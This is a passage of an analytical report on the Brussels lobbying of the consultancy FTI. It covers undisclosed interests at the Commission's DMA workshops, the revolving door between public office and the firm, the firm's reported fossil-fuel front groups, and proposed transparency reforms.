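Public events raise the same problem, because a consultant can ask a company a friendly question without telling the audience that the company is a client. Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO looked into this at six workshops that the Commission held in March 2024, where gatekeepers explained how they would comply with the DMA and took questions from users and competitors. Silva, Vranken and Bank, in *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, counted nearly 4,000 registrations and linked about one in five to a gatekeeper through a contract, funding or membership. Adding the gatekeepers' own employees brings the share to 26%. The registrations included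 263 from 53 lobby consultancies, 22 of which worked for gatekeepers.

The study's clearest example of an undeclared interest comes from Amazon's workshop. A scholar from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, asked whether complying with the DMA was costly, and nobody mentioned that Amazon funds the centre.

Silva and colleagues mention FTI once, in a list of consultancies at Alphabet's workshop. Alphabet registered 48 of its own employees, and Silva and colleagues also count 24 lawyers, 28 lobbyists from consultancies and 13 people from trade associations. They don't say how many of the 28 came from FTI or whether any of them spoke. The Commission had invited consultants and outside lawyers to join online rather than attend in person (European Commission, 2024).

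Google was an FTI client in both 2023 and 2024, but the researchers identified the link by checking firms against their declared clients, which doesn't show who sent a particular consultant. FTI had many other clients with an interest in the DMA's progress. Its 2023 declaration listed the law under TikTok but not under Google, so FTI's staff could have been there for TikTok, or to stay informed.

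The study's most damaging finding about the consultancies, originally that none had declared a link to a gatekeeper when registering, is no longer reliable. Vranken (2024), in *Attendees DMA compliance workshops*, had asked the Commission for the participants' names and affiliations. The first files omitted the affiliations, and the "updated list" the Commission sent after he asked again was still incomplete. In December 2024 CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, gave the researchers documents showing that it had declared its links. SOMO has since added a correction at the top of its version acknowledging that many registrants had declared theirs.

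Silva and colleagues maintain that their conclusions are still accurate. Their estimate of how many participants had links to gatekeepers still holds, because they worked it out from other sources. The charge of concealment is much weaker, because it is unclear from the article whether FTI's staff declared the Google contract. The Commission was also responsible for some of the secrecy, since it collected the answers but left most of them out of the list it released. For the 2025 round, the European Commission (2025) put the list of participants online.

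The study also compares 388 people on the gatekeepers' side with about 80 officials in the Commission's DMA unit, but the first figure is probably too high. It is the sum of the registrations at six workshops, so anyone who signed up for two may have been counted twice. Ten employees of the law firm Freshfields, for example, registered for both Apple's workshop and Meta's. The gatekeepers still had far more people available than the DMA unit.

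### The revolving door

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, says that public officials who move to private jobs may have conflicts of interest, misuse confidential information or lobby former colleagues who are also friends. The Ombudsman also notes that private-sector experience can be useful to the institutions.

FTI's clearest case is Ondřej Kovařík, a Czech member of the European Parliament from 2019. His mandate ended on 30 July 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Outgoing Members*, and FTI announced in a press release on 28 May 2026 that he had joined its Brussels office as a senior adviser on financial services. FTI Consulting (2026) called him a lead negotiator on the EU's cryptocurrency regulation and said his legislative work had also covered AI. FTI had eight cryptocurrency clients in 2023, the year Parliament and Council adopted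 that regulation. His knowledge is valuable to a firm with such clients, but that is not evidence that he favoured them while in office.

The timing appears to comply with the rules. Since May 2023, former members have had to wait six months after leaving before lobbying Parliament, as Agence Europe's *Former MEPs now prohibited from lobbying European Parliament within six months* reported. Kovařík's six months ended in January 2026, four months before FTI's announcement. Former Commissioners must wait two years before lobbying the Commission.

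Transparency International EU considers six months far too short. Its director, van Hulten (2023), in *Qatargate reforms*, called the period "purely symbolic" because Parliament does little legislative work in the first six months after an election. This argument applies poorly to Kovařík, who left a year into the term, when his former colleagues were busy legislating. A better objection is that the rule covers only lobbying. Shari Hinds, also of Transparency International EU, told Euronews that some activities influence EU decisions without necessarily counting as lobbying. These could well include advising clients on how to deal with Parliament, which is part of the job FTI described.

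On digital policy, the nearest case is a managing director who joined FTI in March 2026 to advise technology, media and telecoms clients. The recruit had worked in Meta's EU affairs team, then advised the French members of Renew Europe, the European Parliament's liberal group, on digital policy, and then ran European government affairs for the AI company xAI. FTI Consulting (2026) presented this background as an advantage and quoted Hans Hack saying that the recruit had "been on both sides of the table". This is a real example of the revolving door, but a modest one, because the recruit's public job was as a political adviser and FTI hired them from a technology company.

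Carl-Christian Buhr's case is less certain. He held a Parliament access pass through FTI from 5 May to 6 September 2016, according to LobbyFacts. Before that, he had worked in the cabinets of Commissioners Neelie Kroes, from 2010 to 2014, and then Phil Hogan, who was responsible for agriculture, until 2016. He later headed the Commission's IT security unit and became deputy head of cabinet to Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for the digital economy. Biographies published by the CYBERSEC Forum and in the International Institute of Communications' *Carl-Christian Buhr (Dr)* describe his Commission career but do not mention FTI.

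The dates would fit a few months at FTI between two public jobs, but a pass alone does not prove that Buhr worked there or show which clients or subjects he handled. He joined Gabriel's cabinet from the IT security unit, not straight from FTI. Commission officials need its permission to take outside work while on leave. If Buhr took such work, the Commission's decision should record any conditions, and anyone can request it.

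FTI doesn't recruit only former insiders, but it openly values experience in government. In January, it announced that a former NATO director had become a senior adviser for its defence work (FTI Consulting, 2026).

### Front groups

In November 2020 The New York Times published an investigation, reprinted in The Japan Times (2020), into FTI's work for oil and gas companies. The newspaper interviewed a dozen former FTI employees, reviewed hundreds of internal documents and traced the registration of campaign websites. It found that FTI had helped run at least 15 campaigns that promoted fossil fuels.

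One of these, Texans for Natural Gas, described itself as a local organisation with more than 400,000 supporters. Its spokeswoman was a director at FTI, and FTI employees launched its petitions and wrote opinion pieces for local newspapers in its name. Its website carried testimonials from three women, two of them with stock photographs. Another group, the Main Street Investors Coalition, said it represented small shareholders, but several industry organisations, including the National Association of Manufacturers, had started it. Five employees of Compass Lexecon, the FTI subsidiary that later wrote the Google-funded study of the DMA, produced a report for the association arguing that activist shareholders tend not to increase a company's value.

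An FTI employee also created a fake Facebook profile of a middle-aged Texan woman to monitor environmental protesters. An internal document from 2015 described ways to disrupt online discussions, such as asking endless questions or cluttering a thread with badly spelled posts.

FTI's spokesman, Matthew Bashalany, rejected the article's account as "false, misleading and defamatory" and said, "We hide behind no one." He conceded that the Facebook profile was wrong and broke company policy, and he acknowledged the stock photographs but said the testimonials were real. He said that senior managers had never known of the 2015 document and that FTI had never acted on it.

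FTI has a point about some of the groups. Texans for Natural Gas named its oil and gas company funders on its website, and Energy In Depth, a news site for which FTI staff wrote, named the trade association behind it. However, former employees said that Exxon Mobil also gave direction on Energy In Depth's articles, which the site did not disclose. Bashalany said that FTI's staff approached companies for input, "not the other way around". A reader who saw a Texans for Natural Gas article in a local paper could also easily have thought concerned residents wrote it. The article behind these criticisms relies partly on unnamed former employees, but FTI's own admissions and the internal documents support much of it.

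In June 2022 the Democrats who led the House Natural Resources Committee asked FTI and four other public relations firms for nine years of documents about campaigns for the oil, gas and coal industries. FTI answered that confidentiality agreements or legal privilege covered the material, and that it would ask its clients for consent. According to a letter from the House Natural Resources Committee (2022), FTI eventually reported that half of the clients had replied, and all of those had refused. It would not say who the clients were or how many there were. The committee threatened to issue a subpoena.

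FTI's general counsel expressed surprise at this, pointing out that the firm had met committee staff four times since June. Yi and Holland (2022) describe the reply in *Hybrid Oversight Hearing*, a memo for Republican members that presents the inquiry as an attack on a lawful industry and on free speech. At the hearing on 14 September, the subcommittee's chair, Katie Porter, said the subcommittee had been unable to obtain documents from FTI and had begun the subpoena process. FTI said it was still cooperating, according to News From The States' *PR work for ‘Big Oil’ helped stymie climate action*. The House Natural Resources Committee published a staff report the same day, and the cases it highlighted in *Committee Staff Release New Hearing Report* (2022) concern other firms. Republicans won the House that November and took control of the committee from the Democrats in January 2023.

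The inquiry therefore added little to the evidence about FTI's campaigns, but FTI's refusal to tell a US congressional committee how many fossil fuel clients it had contrasts with its practice in Brussels. There it lists its clients by name, including oil companies, because it needs to be on the register to get meetings with senior officials. FTI and its clients evidently accept disclosure when access depends on it.

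Neither The New York Times nor the committee was investigating FTI's work for technology companies or its Brussels office. A different team ran the American campaigns, although both it and the Brussels office were part of FTI's Strategic Communications segment. The American campaigns are a good reason to ask who is behind a campaign that FTI supports in Europe, but they don't show that the Brussels office has used the same methods for a technology company.

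Silva and colleagues describe technology front groups in Brussels. Their main example is ACT | The App Association, which claims to represent app developers and gets half of its $13.5 million budget from Apple. They do not connect FTI with ACT. Compass Lexecon published its study of the DMA under its own name, so that study was not the work of a front group either.

### The industry's defence and the proposed reforms

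Consultancies argue that companies have a right to be heard and to pay for help making their case. The EU treaties support the right to be heard, since they require the institutions to let citizens and associations make their views known and the Commission to consult the people a law affects. A small company may need a consultancy more than Google does, because it can't afford its own Brussels office. In *Concerns about lack of transparency in competition policy discourse* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC accepts that people may represent whom they wish and objects only when they don't disclose it.

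Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, told Silva and colleagues that the present system favours those with more resources. BEUC concedes that disclosure would not change this advantage.

The industry also points to its rules. The code of conduct of the European Public Affairs Consultancies' Association (EPACA), the trade body for lobby consultancies, requires members to tell the EU institutions who they are and what interest they represent. The Transparency Register's own code, which FTI accepted when it registered, has a similar requirement. These rules are sensible, but they govern what lobbyists tell officials, and the public learns whose interest a lobbyist represents only if the officials publish it.

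Most of the watchdogs' proposals after the DMA workshops aim to close this gap. Corporate Europe Observatory's version of *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network* proposes that the registration form ask whether a gatekeeper has hired or funded the participant's organisation or is a member of it. Participants would also give their Transparency Register number, and speakers would declare any conflict of interest before speaking. BEUC likewise wants the Commission's competition department to make disclosure compulsory for speakers at its events.

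These changes would take little effort, but they would work better for a think tank with a few funders than for FTI. FTI's register number leads to a list of dozens of clients, and confirming that a gatekeeper has hired the firm doesn't show which client the consultant is representing that day. The form would need a direct question about that.

The groups also want the Commission to bar obvious front groups from attending. This would be harder to do fairly, because someone would have to decide which groups count as fronts, and funding alone is a poor test. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, received 1.5% of its budget from Apple and still filed complaints about Apple's compliance with the DMA. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that such links should be disclosed even when the recipient is critical of the donor.

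Hinds wants penalties that would better deter former politicians and officials. A longer ban on lobbying Parliament might have delayed some of Kovařík's work, depending on how the rule treated advice to clients.

None of these proposals would reveal what FTI asks officials to do for its technology clients. That would require the Commission to record the client and the request whenever it met a consultancy, or the EU to ask lobbyists for their arguments in its register, as Germany already does in its own.
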